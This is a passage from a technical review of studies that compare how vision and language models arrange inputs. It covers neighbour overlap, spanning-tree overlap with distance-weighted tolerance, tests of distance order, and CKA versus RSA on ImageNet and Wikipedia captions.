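The result at σ = 0.1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because that bandwidth may be too narrow to include any neighbours. On the same 1,024 Wikipedia images, Koepke and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.799 between an input and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, which is a distance of about 0.63 for unit-length vectors. At σ = 0.1, the formula gives a value of about 0.000000002 for that distance. The nearest neighbours in OpenLLaMA are farther away, so the value is even smaller.

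If the vectors have unit length, as in the original protocol, both tables therefore contain ones on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else. Any two such tables are nearly identical, whether or not the pairing is correct, which would explain both the raw scores near 1 and the calibrated scores near zero. At σ = 0.5, a typical nearest neighbour gets a value of about 0.45 in DINOv2 and 0.14 in OpenLLaMA, and agreement appears. The test at σ = 0.1 may have found no agreement on local distances because its tables contained almost no information about them.

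### Comparing the lengths of shared links

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in scale and in whether they depend on distances. To separate these differences, You and colleagues use a global measure that ignores distances, the share of spanning-tree links that two representations have in common:

$$\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1},$$

where T<sub>X</sub> and T<sub>Y</sub> are the sets of links in the two trees. In the four-point example, X and Y score 1. For the earlier representation Z, whose tree consists of A–B, A–C and B–D, the score with X is 1/3.

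A random pairing sends each link of one tree to a random pair of inputs, and n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs are links in the other tree, so the score expected by chance is 2/n. This is about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. For four points it is 1/2, so the score of 1/3 for X and Z is below chance.

You and colleagues computed this score and neighbour overlap at k = 10 for 204 pairs of vision and language models, again on the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. They took the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrated it with 500 shuffles. Both scores were significant for every pair of models and generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They conclude that the models' agreement on relations extends from local neighbourhoods to global structure.

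They then added distances to both measures. Each distance table is first divided by its own 90th percentile. A link that both representations contain then counts for

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log a-\log b|}{\tau}\right)$$

instead of 1, where a and b are its two lengths and τ is the tolerance. This equals the shorter length divided by the longer, raised to the power 1/τ. Links that only one representation contains still count for nothing, so the set of shared links stays the same and only the demand on their lengths changes.

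For X and its squared table, the three tree links have length ratios of 0.15, 0.31 and 0.61 after normalisation. Their tree score is 1 without the weights, 0.36 with the weights at τ = 1, and 0.002 with the weights at τ = 0.1.

For the real models, the two scores fell almost in parallel:

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link 10% shorter in one representation | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
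|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A moderate mismatch is enough to produce the fall to under 6%. If the differences |log a − log b| follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average weight is τ/(τ + m). With m = 0.16, this gives 86%, 38% and 6%, very close to the figures for neighbours. A difference of 0.16 means one length is about 17% greater than the other. The figures for trees fit a mean of about 0.19. This estimate is rough, because the best pair of layers may change with τ and the percentages come from calibrated scores.

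When a vision model and a language model share a neighbour, their normalised distances to it typically differ by somewhat less than a fifth. Whether that is close agreement depends on how much such distances vary. If all nearest neighbours are about equally far away, shuffling the distances among the shared pairs of neighbours would give a similar mismatch, and the agreement would not be specific to individual pairs.

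You et al. expected the scores to fall as the tolerance tightened, and they gave more weight to the trend with model size. That trend weakened for both measures, and tests within model families confirmed this. If the typical mismatch were the same for every pair of models, the stricter score would be a fixed fraction of the ordinary one and would rank the models in the same order. The mismatch must therefore vary between pairs, or the stricter scores must be noisier.

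Noise matters more at the strictest tolerances, where only links with nearly identical lengths count. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of model pairs were still significant for neighbours but only 40.2% for trees. The tree has only 1,023 links, compared with 10,240 entries in the neighbour lists, so it offers far fewer chances of a near-exact match. This could explain the gap without any difference between local and global structure.

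The same weakening appeared with cosine similarity and with 143 pairs of video and language models. It also appeared when the researchers kept the links but adjusted the distances for how the data spread around each input. With this adjustment, about 3% of each score remained at τ = 0.01.

### How global are the shared tree links?

Shi and colleagues reply that tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap at k = 1. Every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. The tree consists of exactly the links that merge clusters as the threshold rises. When the threshold reaches the length of an input's shortest link, the input is still on its own, so that link merges it into a cluster and is part of the tree.

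These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any tree. Each of the n inputs has one, but two inputs that are each other's nearest neighbours share a single link, and there can be at most n/2 such pairs. In X, all three tree links are of this kind.

Shi and colleagues compared 136 vision–language pairs on 2,047 Wikipedia images and captions and found that nearest-neighbour links made up 84 to 85% of each tree. Among the tree links shared by both models, the median proportion of nearest-neighbour links was 87.5% at the middle layers and 88.9% at the last layers. Tree overlap was typically only 1.2 to 1.3 times the neighbour overlap at k = 1. These results make the correlation of 0.968 much less surprising and explain why the two scores fell together as the tolerance tightened.

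But the same figures show that the models also share some of the remaining links, which Shi and colleagues call bridges. Bridges make up about 15% of the links in each tree and 11 to 12.5% of the shared links, so a nearest-neighbour link is only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely to be shared as a bridge. Bridge overlap exceeded chance in 93% of the pairs at the middle layers and in all of them at the last layer. It is unclear whether bridge overlap rises with model size. For the BLOOMZ language models at the last layer, the trend was 0.57, with an adjusted p-value of 0.23.

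Even the bridges are weak evidence of global agreement, because most join small neighbouring groups and few span long distances. With 300 points in 12 clusters, as in the test of RTD-lite, only 11 of the tree's 299 links run between clusters, so two representations could arrange the clusters completely differently and still share 96% of their links. A high tree overlap therefore does not show that two models agree on how the main groups are arranged. Evidence of agreement at that scale has to come from other measures, such as calibrated CKA at layers fixed in advance.

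### Do the models share the order of distances?

Models that share neighbours but not distances might agree on the order of all distances and differ only in how they stretch them, like X and its squared table. Gröger and colleagues similarly suggest that different training objectives lead to different distance scales but preserve the order of neighbours.

Shi and colleagues tested this on the same 136 pairs of models. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with the best function that never decreases. If the models differed only by stretching, the second fit would remove the error left by the first. It removed a median of 0.04% of the total discrepancy at one depth and 0.12% at the other. In every pair, the gain was below the 10% threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful improvement. Image and language models therefore differ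 in which pairs of inputs they place closer together, not just in the scale of their distances.

Training objectives can produce pure stretching in theory. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised setting with a finite set of inputs, in which learners are trained to tell related inputs from unrelated ones. With unlimited data, a learner using one common objective (InfoNCE) recovers the true squared distances D. A learner using another (the spectral contrastive loss) arrives at

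$$g(D)=2\left(1-e^{-D/2t}\right),$$

where t is a constant called the temperature. This function always increases, so both learners put the distances in the same order, but it compresses the long ones.

Simulations matched the theory, although learners needed a lot of data to agree on the order of distances. None of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs with up to 2<sup>28</sup> examples (about 270 million), but 94 pairs did with 2<sup>34</sup> (about 17 billion). The distances themselves still differed at 2<sup>40</sup> examples (about 1.1 trillion), as the theory predicted.

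Real networks did not behave this way. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives on up to 500,000 small computer-generated images from the CIFAR-5m dataset. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs failed even the test for agreement on neighbour sets. Fitting an increasing function between the two sets of distances removed a median of only 15% of the error left by a straight-line fit. It removed 100% in a check where the two sets differed only by the theoretical function.

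### Coarse and fine structure on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues used photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to look for the source of the disagreement between images and text. They had a Gemini model describe each photograph at several lengths, up to 500 words, and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. For each pair of models, they searched for the best layers and then applied calibration.

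As a reference, they measured how well two models of the same modality agree. The RSA score, here a Spearman correlation of cosine distances, was about 0.95 for vision models from the same family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The agreement between vision and language models can then be expressed as a share of this same-modality ceiling:

| Measure | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
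| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA between class averages | 84% |
| RSA within classes | 77–85% |
| RSA over all images | 51–58% |

The figure for class averages comes from a score of 0.79 between vision and language, compared with 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models.

Gains from longer captions stopped at 100 to 250 words overall and at about 100 words within classes. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the Gemini captions grew longer, while language models given the same captions agreed with one another at 0.92 to 0.99. With the original short captions, two language models from different families agreed at only 0.75, which suggests that those captions are a noisy basis for any comparison.

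#### Where CKA and RSA part ways

To find out why CKA is so much closer to its ceiling than RSA is, the researchers reduced each representation to its largest principal components and added the others step by step. For DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA fell by only 0.01, because the top three components account for 80% of its weight, although they contain less than a third of the variance in either model.

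The smaller components contain more than noise. As they were added, each model's distances came closer to those of its full representation. For two vision models or two language models, RSA fell by at most 0.02 from its peak. So models of the same modality agree on the structure in these components, but vision models and language models do not agree with each other.

#### Is the disagreement greatest within classes?

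In Koepke and colleagues' results, within-class RSA reaches 77–85% of its ceiling, about the same share as for class averages and far above the 51–58% for all images. If "fine" refers to differences between images of the same class, these percentages don't support their claims that the gap is largest where the structure is finest and that the disagreement lies within classes.

The score over all images reflects very little about differences within classes. With 15 images in each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair of images in a thousand comes from a single class. The rest of the score depends on comparisons across classes, such as whether a particular photograph of a dog is closer to one of a bus or one of a teapot. Image and language models differ most in these cross-class distances.

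The claim works better if "fine" refers to the smaller components. Across the 12 language models, adding these components lowered RSA by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images but only 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages. Averaging removes the differences between photographs of the same class, so those differences contribute to the disagreement. But they appear to affect how an image relates to other classes more than how it relates to images in its own class.

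The percentages are also hard to compare because each has a different ceiling. If two vision models agree less within classes than overall, the same cross-modal score is a larger percentage of the within-class ceiling. The percentages may come from different layers too, because the layer search picks the layers that agree best in each case. Comparing the uncorrected scores at the same layers would show how much of the contrast remains.
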